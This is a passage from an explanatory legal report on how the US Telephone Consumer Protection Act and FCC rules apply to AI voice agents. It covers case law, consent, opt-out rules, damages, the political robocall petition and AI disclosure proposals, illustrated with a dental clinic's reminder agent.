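The FCC's reason for its ruling, that nobody is speaking, applies equally well to models such as GPT-Live, which produce sound directly. An operator could argue that the ruling doesn't cover these models, because the FCC limited it to "current" AI technologies and they came later.

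One weakness of the ruling is that it gives judges no detailed reply to the argument that a conversing agent is different. No commenter opposed the FCC's conclusions, so the agency never had to answer a serious version of that argument.

### Why judges can now disagree with the FCC

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). FCC rulings still had special weight in TCPA cases because of the Hobbs Act, under which appeals courts hear certain direct challenges to agency orders. Many trial judges took this to mean that they had to follow the FCC's orders in lawsuits between private parties.

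The Supreme Court rejected that view in June 2025, by six votes to three, in a TCPA dispute over faxes. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, trial judges in civil enforcement cases must now interpret the law themselves, while giving the agency's interpretation "appropriate respect". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (2025) quotes Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for the Court, which lets judges assess independently whether the agency's interpretation "is correct". A patient suing the clinic can therefore cite the 2024 ruling, but the clinic can ask the judge to reject it.

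Two appeals courts have since used this freedom and reached different results on whether text messages are calls, as the FCC has long treated them. In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, held that texts are not "telephone calls" for private claims under the TCPA's Do Not Call provisions, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*. Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision* (2026) sets out one argument for that result, which is that Congress amended the TCPA four times without adopting the FCC's view for those claims. In *Howard*, the Ninth Circuit agreed with the FCC that a text is a call under the artificial-voice provisions. The decisions don't strictly conflict, because the courts interpreted different subsections, but operators can no longer assume that courts will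 follow the FCC's interpretation.

### Does conversation make a voice less artificial?

A company defending its agent could argue that Congress in 1991 was regulating machines that recited a message and couldn't listen. On this argument, Congress put "artificial" beside "prerecorded" because both words described such machines, and for residential lines it added that the voice must "deliver a message". The company could say that an agent that answers questions and stops when interrupted is more like a receptionist than a tape, so the 1991 wording shouldn't apply to it.

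This is a respectable argument, since judges often interpret a word by the words around it. But "artificial" describes the voice, not the conversation. In ordinary English, a thing is artificial if people made it to replace something natural, however well it works, so an artificial hand that can pick up an egg is still artificial. The word also doesn't have to mean something like "recorded", because speech synthesisers were already on sale when Congress wrote the law.

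The phrase "to deliver a message" appears only in paragraph (B), so it cannot help the company with a call that paragraph (A) covers, such as the one to the patient's mobile. Even on a landline, an agent that tells a patient about Thursday's check-up has delivered a message, whatever else they discuss. The phrase might help if the agent only asks questions, as in a survey.

The law's purpose doesn't support the argument either. In the findings that *Howard* quotes, Congress called "automated or prerecorded telephone calls" a nuisance regardless of their content. The Ninth Circuit described the harm as answering a call and hearing such a voice "rather than the voice of a live person". Some people may well prefer a good agent to a recording, or even to a rushed receptionist. The FCC accepted in 2024 that AI calls will not annoy everyone, but responded that people can consent to the calls they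 want.

*Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023) suggests that an AI agent's voice is artificial. In a passage that the FCC cites, the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice as "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". An operator could argue that software has no voice, because the court also relied on a dictionary definition of "voice" as a sound from the human larynx. But on that reading an "artificial voice" could hardly exist.

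That sentence is the closest thing to an appellate ruling on voice agents, but *Trim* was about silent text messages, and no party was defending an AI voice. In the passage, which the law firm Severson & Werson reproduces, the court supports its description with a 2021 magazine article about AI voice actors. The FCC then cited *Trim* in its own ruling, so the two authorities are less independent than they appear.

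Under the plain reading, paragraph (A) also seems to cover a call to a friend's cell phone from someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a device that reads typed sentences aloud, because the friend hears an artificial voice. A judge would probably try to avoid that awkward result, perhaps by finding that the friend had consented or by limiting "artificial voice" to speech that no person is composing. Neither approach would help the clinic much, because the language model writes the agent's replies.

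The ban does not cover AI that imitates a person without making a sound. In *Risher v. Adecco*, a man who had received text messages from a chatbot argued in a federal court in California that the chatbot was meant to give the impression of an interactive human voice. According to a summary on JD Supra, the judge called this position "not frivolous" but rejected it in November 2022 because text messages are not voices. Unlike that chatbot, a voice agent produces sound. If the clinic sent its reminder as a written text, the artificial-voice ban would not apply, although other parts of the TCPA might.

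### When a person starts the call

In October 2020, the Republican National Committee (RNC) sent Jacob Howard a text message with a video of Ivanka Trump. His phone downloaded the video automatically, but he had to tap it to hear anything. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the text was a call and that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice. It still ruled two to one for the RNC because "make" and "initiate" refer to how a call begins, and the RNC did not begin this call with the voice.

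An agent that greets the patient clearly begins the call with its voice. Programming it to wait for the patient's "hello" would probably make no difference, because the court's concern was that a person who answers is "immediately and involuntarily" made to listen, and a person who says hello has not chosen to hear a machine. The court also wrote that an entirely prerecorded voicemail intrudes on people's privacy when they play it back. A synthetic message from the clinic's agent would presumably do the same.

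The result may change if the receptionist rings the patient and asks, "Would you mind if our automated assistant finds you a new time?" The court gave a very similar example, in which a live caller asks whether the other person will take an automated survey, and concluded that such a call is lawful. In another of its examples, an employee puts someone on hold and a recording plays. This second example suggests the receptionist might not need to ask, though a long conversation with an agent takes up much more of a call than a hold message does.

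A trial judge in Illinois had reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, in *Moore v. Farmers Group*. A live salesperson called the plaintiff and then tried to transfer the call, according to Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*. A recording then announced that the number was on a Do Not Call list and should not be transferred. The judge held that making a call means dialling, placing or initiating it, so playing a recording later in the call didn't count as making a call with one.

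*Moore* is a weak precedent for bringing in a sales agent, because the recording in that case stopped a sales call. The plaintiff also argued that the transfer was a second call inside the first. The judge found that the facts didn't support this, but the facts of another case might. If the clinic's system ended the receptionist's call and had the agent call the patient back, the agent would be starting a new call with an artificial voice.

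Judge Rawlinson, who dissented in *Howard*, objected that the majority had in effect replaced "make any call" with "begin any call". The objection has some force, because someone who makes a call using a headset normally uses it throughout. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief in the case, criticized the ruling in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026). The majority replied that the dissent's reading could outlaw ordinary hold messages, and even hold music with singing. That is a good reason to hesitate before banning every recorded sound, but it doesn't show that an agent may conduct nearly the whole call because a person said the first sentence.

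For now, an operator that relies on *Howard* takes a risk outside the western states. Even in those states, the receptionist example only illustrated the court's reasoning, because the case was about a text message. The arrangement also requires a person to start every call, which removes much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

Having a person supervise the agent is a weaker defence. Some call centres use soundboards, which let a live employee listen to the other person and press buttons to play recorded replies. NorthStar Alarm Services and Yodel Technologies asked the FCC to rule on these calls. In 2020, the FCC decided that an employee's presence did not "negate the clear statutory prohibition" on starting a call with a recorded voice. It relied on that decision in its 2024 ruling on AI. Soundboards arguably involve more human control than a voice agent does, since a person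 chooses every reply. A clinic employee who watches several of the agent's calls and can step in doesn't change the voice that patients hear when they answer.

The soundboard decision is consistent with *Howard* if a recorded clip opens the call. The two could conflict if the employee greets the patient personally before playing any clips. The FCC uses "make" and "initiate" interchangeably, much as the Ninth Circuit did, so it may also have trouble explaining why such a call is illegal.

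### How a plaintiff can show that the voice was synthetic

A plaintiff usually can't prove at the outset what technology the caller used. When a company asks for early dismissal, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. For a residential line, one federal court listed the elements of the claim as a call to the plaintiff's home number, an artificial or prerecorded voice that delivered a message, and a lack of consent. TCPAWorld's *NO ROBOTS, NO MERCY* (2026), from a blog by lawyers who defend companies, reports that the court also suggested such a claim doesn't require an autodialler.

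A bare statement that the voice was recorded isn't enough to avoid dismissal. In *Fluker v. Ally Financial*, the plaintiff reported about forty calls a month for twenty months, and the Sixth Circuit still upheld the dismissal in July 2025. According to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2025), the court wrote that simple observations would have been enough, such as being unable to interrupt the speaker or hearing long silences in the middle of the message.

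Other plaintiffs have succeeded with modest details. Douglas Blair told a court in Washington state that a caller selling car insurance sounded "unnaturally perfect". He also received voicemails on three days, all at 10:02 a.m., with the same generic sales pitch. Manatt's *Timing, Content and 'Unnatural' Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* reports that the judge let the case continue but dismissed his claim for triple damages because he had not shown that the violations were wilful or knowing.

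TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Kansas judge accepted nearly identical generic voicemails as sufficient, even though some cut off mid-sentence. The law firm Klein Moynihan reports that most judges in the federal court for northern Illinois accept any description of the call that explains why the plaintiff thought it was recorded. Two or more supporting facts are usually enough.

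These clues work better for recordings than for voice agents. An agent can stop when someone interrupts and can word every message differently, so a good one may give the plaintiff little to describe. Pauses may still reveal it, as the slow replies in the freight test suggest. But people pause too, especially when looking something up, and faster models will make this clue less useful.

A company's own advertising may be better evidence. The plaintiff in *Newman v. Abstrakt Marketing Group* pointed out that the company's website promoted "voicemail drops", which automatically leave recorded messages. The judge refused to dismiss the case, according to TCPAWorld's *DENIED!* (2026). A voice-AI platform that publishes a success story about a clinic's agent could give the clinic's patients the same kind of evidence. If a case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can also demand records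 from the clinic and the platform that should show which calls the agent handled.

### Pending lawsuits over AI sales calls

Several people have sued over what they say were AI sales calls. Their claims are unproven, and the most detailed one shows how hard it can be to identify the technology used in a call.

In *Baus v. Allstate Insurance Company*, filed in Washington state on 9 November 2026, a man says a caller named "Lisa" rang his home phone in November 2022 and offered to save him up to $450 on car insurance. According to Levine (2026), in *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls*, the man says he could tell the voice was artificial from its unnatural pauses, out-of-place phrases and identical repeated questions. A lawyer for the company that allegedly placed the calls admits that the company rang him but denies that it used an artificial or prerecorded voice.

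The alleged calls predate both the FCC's ruling and today's voice agents, so the case may turn out to be about simpler software. It involves a residential line, so the court may have to consider whether the voice was delivering a message, and an offer to save someone $450 surely counts as one.

A separate lawsuit, *Fennessy v. The Allstate Corporation*, concerns calls to a cell phone in July 2026. Levine reports that the calls included a voicemail from "Eliza with Allstate" about a quote that the plaintiff had supposedly requested online. Neither court had ruled by 21 November.

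Other complaints involve a wide range of businesses:

- A Massachusetts man says Cambridge Honda repeatedly rang to ask whether he wanted to sell his car, as Kalmowitz (2026), in *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls*, reports.
- A suit in Michigan accuses Mortgage One Funding, or telemarketers working for it, of pitching refinancing in a synthetic or prerecorded voice, according to Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026).
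- Credit One Bank faces a claim that it used "a recording or AI voice" to ring people who weren't its customers and carried on after they asked it to stop, according to Richards (2026), in *Credit One called noncustomers with a prerecorded AI voice*.
- A suit in Texas accuses a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of using AI calls to find clients for mass injury cases, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*.

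Some of these plaintiffs avoid choosing between a recording and an AI voice, which is sensible because the TCPA bans both. But a court could then rule for them without deciding whether a conversing agent's voice is artificial, for example if the evidence showed that the bank had played a recording. A clear answer is more likely to come from a case in which the company admits using a voice agent and disputes only the law.

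Few defence lawyers seem eager to argue that an AI agent's voice is not "artificial". In TCPAWorld's *AI VOICE*, one of them writes that calls from generative AI use a prerecorded or artificial voice and that "there's just no escaping that reality". The warning also advertises the lawyer's firm, which sells advice to worried companies, but conceding the point is hardly in its clients' interest.

The FCC could change the rules for some callers before any court decides. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that the FCC has asked for comments on a petition from the advocacy group Club for Growth to let political callers call cell phones without prior consent, including with AI voices.

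## What consent does an agent need before it calls?

An agent generally needs the recipient's prior express consent before it calls a mobile phone, and FCC rules require that consent in writing if the agent is selling something. It can make a few informational or political calls to a home landline without consent, and it rarely needs consent to call an ordinary business landline. Some of these rules are in doubt. One appeals court struck down an FCC rule on written consent in 2025, and another refused to apply a different one in February 2026. In November, the FCC also changed what a business must do when someone tells it to stop.

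### Consent by type of line and type of call

The table summarises the FCC's main rule on calls with an artificial voice, from *Delivery restrictions* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. "Consent" here means prior express consent, which can be spoken. State laws can be stricter.

| Purpose of the call | Mobile phone | Home landline | Business landline |
|---|---|---|---|
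| Emergency | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| Informational | Consent | None for up to three calls in 30 days | None needed |
| Healthcare message from a provider covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law | Consent, unless the call meets a narrow exemption | None for up to one call a day and three a week | None needed |
| Telemarketing | Written consent | Written consent | None needed |
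| Political | Consent | None for up to three calls in 30 days | None needed |

A caller needs consent to exceed the limits for home landlines, but a Federal Register notice confirms that this consent can be oral. The limits apply to calls the business makes, so unanswered calls presumably count. An agent that redials every hour could reach the monthly limit in an afternoon.

Tax-exempt nonprofits face looser consent rules. They can make up to three calls in 30 days to a home landline without consent, and their telemarketing calls to mobiles need only ordinary consent. Calls to a mobile that is also someone's residential line, as in *Howard*, still need consent under the mobile rules, despite the home-line allowances.

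The business column has exceptions too. A medical office's emergency line, the phone in a hospital patient's room and any line whose owner pays for incoming calls get much the same protection as a mobile number.

### The Do Not Call list

Telemarketers have a second set of duties, which apply even when a human makes the call. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, runs the National Do Not Call Registry, where people list home and mobile numbers that they don't want telemarketers to call. Sellers pay for access to the list. The fee rose to $85 per area code, or $23,425 for the whole country, on 1 October 2026, according to *Telemarketers face $85 per area code* (Rijo, 2026).

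A seller may still call a number on the registry if the person has given signed permission or has recently done business with the company. A recent purchase lifts only the registry's restriction, so an agent with an artificial voice would still need written consent to call that customer, though a human salesperson would not. The registry does not cover informational or political calls.

Each telemarketer must also keep its own list of people who have asked it not to call. A request normally covers the company that called and any affiliates the person would reasonably expect to be covered.

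Slow agents could break a less familiar rule, the limit on abandoned calls. A telemarketer may abandon no more than 3% of answered calls, measured over 30 days for each campaign. A sales call made with an artificial voice and written consent does not count as abandoned if the message starts within two seconds of the end of the person's greeting. In the freight test, the median wait for a real answer was 2.4 seconds or more. An agent can start faster with a prepared opening line, but software that pauses to check for voicemail may delay it past the two-second limit.

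### Does consent to sales calls have to be in writing?

The TCPA requires only "prior express consent", but the FCC added a rule that consent to telemarketing calls must be written. Its rules define written consent as a signed agreement that gives the phone number and clearly authorises the seller to make sales calls with an autodialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice. An electronic signature is enough.

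The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the FCC's written-consent requirement for prerecorded marketing calls on 25 February 2026 in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of Texas*. The plaintiff had given the pest-control company his phone number when he signed up for a service plan. He said the company then made several such calls to him without his written consent.

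According to Joseph's *Fifth Circuit rejects FCC’s TCPA written‑consent rule for marketing calls*, an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court held that oral consent was enough because neither the law nor definitions of "express consent" from the time it was passed required writing. The court then found that the plaintiff had consented by providing his number. He had put no limit on the calls he would accept, and he had never objected to them or asked the company to stop.

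The argument that consent need not be written is strong. Congress used the same phrase, "prior express consent", for all calls that need consent, and it is hard to see how it could require a signature for a sales call but not for a reminder. The finding that the plaintiff had consented is more doubtful. People give a pest-control company their number so that it can arrange a visit, and few would say they had *expressly* agreed to recorded advertising.

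The decision binds federal trial judges in those three states. Judges elsewhere can follow it or not, since they no longer have to accept the FCC's interpretation. The case concerned a mobile phone, but the TCPA uses the same phrase for home lines, so the reasoning should apply to them too. The decision doesn't remove the need for consent or change the separate rule that a seller needs signed permission to call a stranger on the Do Not Call list.

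A national business would be unwise to throw away its consent forms. Its customers can sue in other states, and even in Texas it may have to prove what someone agreed to. A signed form is much better evidence than an employee's memory of a conversation.

### The end of the one-to-one rule

The FCC had already lost a case over a 2023 rule that would have required separate written consent for each seller. Many companies buy "leads", the contact details that people enter on websites such as insurance comparison pages. One tick on such a page can authorise calls from a long list of sellers.

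The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, struck down this "one-to-one" rule in January 2025, just before it was due to take effect. In *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*, the court held that the rule went beyond the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent", because a person can expressly agree to hear from several sellers at once. The court's formal order followed on 30 April, and the FCC (2025) removed the rule from its regulations that August.

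An operator whose agent calls purchased leads can rely on one consent agreement that covers several sellers, but it has to show that the agreement covers its own calls. It also depends on the lead seller's honesty, because if the lead seller faked the record of a ticked consent box, the person called never consented.

### The clinic's reminder

The dental clinic's reminder is informational, so the call to the patient's mobile needs consent but no signature. If the patient wrote the number on a registration form, *Bradford* supports treating that as consent. The consent would be much harder to dispute if the form also mentioned automated reminders in an artificial voice.

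Consent comes from the person called, so it doesn't pass to whoever gets the number next. The FCC encourages banks that send fraud alerts to check the Reassigned Numbers Database, which shows whether a number may have been reassigned since a given date. A clinic with old patient records has the same reason to use it.

The clinic could also rely on an exemption that lets healthcare providers call mobiles without consent. The main conditions are:

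- The patient gave the clinic the number.
- The call costs the patient nothing and uses none of the minutes in their phone plan.
- The agent gives the clinic's name and contact details at the start.
- The call has a listed purpose, such as an appointment reminder or lab results, and contains no advertising or billing.
- It is concise, "generally one minute or less".
- The clinic sends no more than one message a day and three a week, counting calls and texts together.
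- Each call includes an automated way to opt out, and the clinic honours any request immediately.

The exemption suits a recorded reminder better than a conversation. An agent that finds the patient a new slot could easily take more than a minute. The similar exemption for banks allows extra time to answer customers' questions, but the healthcare exemption doesn't. The clinic also can't easily know whether a patient's plan has unlimited minutes. Consent is a safer basis, with the exemption as a fallback.

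An agent can also turn a reminder into a sales call by accident, because a language model, unlike a recording, may mention an offer that nobody planned. The rule on telemarketing covers any call that "includes or introduces an advertisement", so a tooth-whitening offer in the last ten seconds is enough to bring a call under the rule. HIPAA-covered providers need only ordinary consent for a "health care" message to a mobile, even if it has a marketing element, but to rely on this the clinic would have to argue that whitening is health care. The clinic should tell the agent not to promote anything on reminder calls and check the transcripts for offers.

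### A personal assistant that phones a shop

The TCPA's restriction on artificial voices doesn't cover ordinary business landlines, so an AI agent doesn't need consent to call one. For example, a cyclist's AI assistant can ring a bike shop's landline to ask if a wheel is ready, even if the shop hasn't agreed to speak to an AI.

But many small businesses use a mobile, and the restriction covers all mobile numbers, including those used for business. The assistant would need the shop owner's consent to call one. The owner has presumably put the number on a sign or website so that customers will ring it, and a court might reasonably treat that as consent to customers' calls, including those made through software.

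*Bradford* supports this argument but doesn't settle it. The plaintiff gave his number directly to the company that later called him, while a shop sign displays the number to everyone and doesn't mention artificial voices. As with the pest-control customer, it seems generous to call this consent "express".

The assistant also can't tell from the digits whether a number is a mobile, because people can move a landline number to a mobile phone. The FCC's rule protects a caller who unknowingly makes a voice call to such a number within 15 days of the move, provided the number is not on a Do Not Call list. After that, the assistant's supplier needs up-to-date records of which numbers are mobiles.

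An assistant may also need consent to call a toll-free number. The restriction covers any service "for which the called party is charged for the call". Read literally, that could include a shop's toll-free number, because the shop pays for the calls it receives. A judge may be reluctant to apply the restriction to a business that invites the public to ring at its expense.

A shop owner is unlikely to sue over one polite question about a wheel, but the risk is greater for a company whose assistant makes thousands of similar calls to mobiles. The consent required also depends on the purpose of the call. If the user asks the assistant to ring fifty shops and sell them advertising, the FCC's rules require prior written consent from the shops with mobiles.

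### How people withdraw consent

Someone who has agreed to calls can later revoke that consent. In 2015, the FCC said people could do this in any reasonable way, and a business couldn't insist on its own method. In 2024, it gave callers at most ten business days to honour a request and adopted what became known as the "revoke-all" rule, under which one request would end all of a caller's robocalls and automated texts that required consent. A patient who replied "stop" to a billing text would also have stopped getting appointment reminders that relied on consent.

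The revoke-all rule was due to take effect on 11 April 2025, but four days earlier the FCC postponed it for a year after banking associations asked for a delay. In an order of 6 January 2026, the FCC postponed it again, to 31 January 2027.

Meanwhile, the FCC was working on a replacement. Its October 2025 notice on callers' names also proposed loosening several TCPA rules. Privacy World's *FCC Proposes Amendments to TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2025) describes this as part of "Delete, Delete, Delete", an initiative to remove outdated regulations. An earlier version would also have changed the Do Not Call rules, but the FCC removed those proposals before its unanimous vote.

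*The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the FCC adopted the replacement by three votes to none on 30 September 2026. The replacement took effect on 25 November, 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. Some of the other TCPA proposals from October 2025 are still pending.

The new rule lets a business treat a request to stop an informational call as "applying only to the specific category of informational robocalls and text messages" that prompted it, according to the text quoted in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. For example, a patient could stop billing calls and still get reminders. A request made in response to a marketing call ends all marketing robocalls from that business.

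A business may also choose how people must withdraw consent, as long as it clearly discloses the method in the call or text. It can choose one or more of these:

- an automated voice or key-press system on the call
- a reply to a text with a standard word, such as "stop"
- a website or phone number for opt-out requests.

If the business doesn't choose, it must still accept any reasonable request.

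No commenter opposed narrowing the revoke-all rule, according to the September draft of the order. The bankers' trade group cited a survey in which 62% of respondents were concerned that the rule would make their bank stop sending all messages, including fraud alerts. The group is not a neutral source, but consumer advocates also supported the change.

The National Consumer Law Center wanted businesses to explain that an opt-out request covers only one type of message, and to provide an automated way to stop everything. The FCC left the second idea for a further round of comments, which ends on 28 December 2026. It is also asking whether to cut the deadline for honouring requests from ten business days to seven.

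These safeguards would be useful because the draft rule doesn't define a "category". A clinic might sort its calls into three categories, such as check-up reminders, feedback surveys and unpaid bills, or into ten. The FCC accepts that some people will have to make more than one request but considers the burden minimal. That may be true for patients of a clinic with three categories, but less so for customers of a large bank.

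### When someone says "stop calling" to the agent

On a sales call, the agent should treat "stop calling me" as final and must not answer with a better offer. FCC rules require telemarketing calls with an artificial voice to include an automated way to opt out, by voice or key press. When someone uses it, the system must add the number to the company's do-not-call list and end the call immediately. An agent that can hold a sales conversation can recognize "take me off your list", so it would be hard to argue that the person should have pressed a key.

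Calls that rely on an exemption also need an automated opt-out. If the clinic uses the healthcare exemption, it must stop these calls as soon as the patient asks, with no ten-day grace period.

For informational calls made with consent, the rule depends on whether the clinic has chosen an exclusive method for opting out. If it hasn't, a spoken request counts, and the clinic has up to ten business days to act on it. If it has chosen its website as the only method, and the agent has clearly said so, the FCC's rule allows the clinic to keep calling even after the patient says "stop calling me" and the agent understands the request.

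A clinic would be foolish to use that freedom, because a judge could decide that a person who has plainly said no is no longer consenting, whatever the FCC allows. In *Bradford*, the court ruled for the company partly because the plaintiff had never asked it to stop.

A sensible design for the reminder agent would work like this:

1. The agent recognises a request in ordinary words, including "don't ring me again" and "I'm not interested in these calls".
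2. It may ask one short question, such as "Should I stop the appointment reminders, or all automated calls?" If the answer is unclear, it stops them all.
3. It uses a tool to put the number on a list that the dialling software checks before every call.
4. It confirms the change and hangs up.

The agent needs the tool in step 3 because the language model may retain nothing after the call ends, while the scheduling software may already have another reminder set for next week. If the agent only says "I'll make sure we don't call again", it has done nothing to stop that reminder.

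Step 2 goes further than the current rule requires. A joint proposal from banking, debt-collection and consumer groups would in effect treat customers who don't answer such a question as having asked to stop everything. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities, told the FCC this might not reflect what customers want. That objection is reasonable for warnings of power cuts, but weaker for dental reminders, since a patient who misses one can call the clinic.

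The agent will sometimes misunderstand whether a patient is withdrawing consent. It may treat "Stop, let me find my diary" as a withdrawal, or miss a real request because the cascade transcribes the words wrongly. A second program could search the transcripts for possible requests and send the doubtful ones to an employee. This costs little and gives the clinic a record of what the patient said.

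### What 10,000 unlawful calls could cost

Damages under the TCPA depend on the number of violations, and ComplianceHub.Wiki notes that the law sets no cap. If an agent makes 10,000 unlawful calls and each is one violation, the totals are:

- 10,000 × $500 = $5 million
- 10,000 × $1,500 = $15 million, if the court triples the award for every call.

The result could fall between the two. The operator might have honestly but wrongly believed it had consent for 8,000 of the calls, and made the other 2,000 after people had told the agent to stop. If the court tripled the damages only for those 2,000, the total would be (8,000 × $500) + (2,000 × $1,500) = $7 million, including $2 million added because the operator ignored the requests.

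These sums have little to do with the harm from any one call. They make a mistake in a consent database much more expensive than the same mistake by one employee making calls, because the agent repeats it on every call.

### The request to exempt political calls

The Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI voices, in calls to mobiles without consent. Political callers can already make three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that the exemption would limit the number of calls and include a way to opt out.

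The group argues that the current rules are outdated and restrict free speech (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). It also says AI calls could help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate by reaching more people.

The language argument is reasonable, since few local campaigns can afford callers who speak Vietnamese or Haitian Creole. The free-speech argument is weaker. Political callers raised it at the Supreme Court in 2020, and the Court left the ban on robocalls to mobiles in place for them. Campaigns can also use human callers, or ask voters for consent.

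Opponents include Common Cause, the Center for Democracy and Technology and EPIC, the privacy group that criticised the ruling in *Howard*. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* that Anna Gomez, a Democratic FCC commissioner, urged the agency on 7 October to reject the request. Consumer groups warned of a flood of unwanted and possibly misleading calls just before the midterm elections.

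Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that a waiver could weaken a major deterrent to bad actors. An AI call to a voter's mobile without consent is now illegal regardless of its message. With a waiver, authorities would more often have to prove that the message was deceptive or intimidating, or that the caller broke some other rule. Some state and federal laws would still forbid certain misleading election messages, but a case about what a message meant could easily continue past the election.

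Limits on the number of calls may also protect voters less than they seem to. If the FCC copied the limit for home landlines, each group could call a voter three times in 30 days. Twenty groups interested in a close race could then call the same voter 60 times, and the voter would have to opt out twenty times.

The FCC has some power to grant such a request, because Congress lets it exempt calls to mobile phones if the recipient isn't charged, subject to conditions that protect privacy. The FCC asked for public comments and could have ruled as early as late October. On 20 October, two weeks before the election, The Dispute Index still listed the petition as pending.

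## Must the agent say that it is a machine?

No US federal rule requires a voice agent to say it is a machine. The agent must name the business responsible for the call, and on some calls it must offer an automated way to opt out. The FCC proposed an AI disclosure rule in August 2024 but has not adopted it. A few states require disclosure on certain calls, and a broader disclosure requirement took effect in the European Union in August 2026.

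### What federal rules require now

The eCFR's *Restrictions on Telemarketing, Telephone Solicitation, and Facsimile Advertising* requires every message in an artificial or prerecorded voice to begin by identifying the business or person responsible for the call. A business must give the name it is registered under with its state. If patients know the dental clinic as Elm Street Dental but its owner registered it as ESD Holdings LLC, the agent should probably give both names. During or after the message, the agent must also give a phone number for the business other than the number of the equipment that placed the call.

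Callers must offer an automated opt-out on sales calls and exempted calls, but not on a reminder that a clinic makes with the patient's consent. Saunders and Carter (2024), in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers*, urged the FCC to require the opt-out on every call with an artificial voice. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center and three other groups, they reported that many medical offices tell patients they cannot stop reminder calls because an outside contractor makes them.

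Telemarketers calling homes must also give "the name of the individual caller", a rule written for human callers. An operator might have its agent introduce itself as "Lisa", but the name would make people more likely to think they were talking to a person. These rules don't require the agent to correct that impression.

### The FCC's 2024 proposal

The FCC proposed its disclosure rule six months after it ruled that AI voices count as artificial voices under the TCPA. The rule would apply to an "AI-generated call", which the draft defines as an outbound call that uses "computational technology or other machine learning" to process language and produce a voice or text. This broad definition might include even a simple program that reads out a typed reminder. The FCC asked whether it needed a definition, since the TCPA already covers artificial voices.

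Callers would have to disclose their use of AI twice. When asking for consent, they would have to state clearly that they intended to use AI-generated content, and a consent form for sales calls would need the customer's specific agreement to that use. At the start of each call, the agent would have to say that its voice is AI-generated and name the business.

The draft wording of the second duty is careless. It requires all artificial and prerecorded messages to disclose "whether" they use an AI-generated voice. Taken literally, this would require even a recording of the dentist's own voice to include a statement that the voice is not AI-generated.

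The FCC also asked whether a special tone or an on-screen icon should accompany the disclosure, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while accepting ordinary recordings from the same business.

Another part of the proposal would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls. They would not need the other person's consent or have to prove their disability, but they could not use the exemption for advertising. This would resolve the case of someone who calls a friend's mobile with a device that reads typed sentences aloud.

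The exemption has two legal problems. Congress requires such exemptions to limit the number of calls, but the FCC proposed no numerical limit. It reasoned that a ban on telemarketing and the caller's presence on the line would keep the number down. Calls to mobiles must also be free to the recipient, which a disabled caller has no practical way to check. Saunders and Carter preferred to exclude these voices from the definition of "artificial voice", which would avoid both problems. The FCC worried that telemarketers might exploit such an exclusion, and it would have to explain why a live person's presence matters here when it did not matter for soundboards.

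The comment period closed in October 2024. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists the proposal as a long-term action with its next step "undetermined". The disability exemption is therefore stalled too, although Saunders and Carter also wanted protection for callers with disabilities.

### Which calls should need a disclosure?

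Saunders and Carter thought the FCC's proposal covered too many calls. They saw no need for a new disclosure when a synthetic voice only reads out an appointment time or a login code, because a person has chosen the words and the listener loses nothing by not knowing how the voice was made. They wanted both disclosures for agents that hold conversations and for calls that clone a real person's voice or falsely claim to come from a business or government office.

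Their most persuasive example is a debt collector's agent that asks how much someone can pay and then presses for payment. A language model can invent facts, and it may treat some groups of people more harshly because of biases in its training data. A person who knows the caller is a machine has more reason to check what it says about the debt or their legal rights.

The examples of cloned voices are more alarming but less relevant, because criminals will not announce that the voice is AI. In one, a mother in Georgia heard what sounded like her kidnapped daughter, and a man demanded $50,000. A disclosure rule would have more effect on a lawful business that clones a voice, such as a clinic whose reminders imitate the patient's own dentist.

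The clinic's ordinary reminder is hard to classify under this scheme because it starts as a simple message but becomes a conversation if the patient asks for another day. The clinic cannot predict which patients will do that, so it would have to treat every reminder as a conversation.

Many other commenters also told the FCC that simple informational calls needed no extra consent. The main difficulty for businesses is that the consent they already have might not meet the new rules. The FCC acknowledged that large companies make many calls using permission they collected under the current rules. If the new wording applied to those customers, the companies would have to ask them again or risk lawsuits over calls that are lawful today. The FCC asked whether to let them keep relying on the old permissions, for a limited time or indefinitely.

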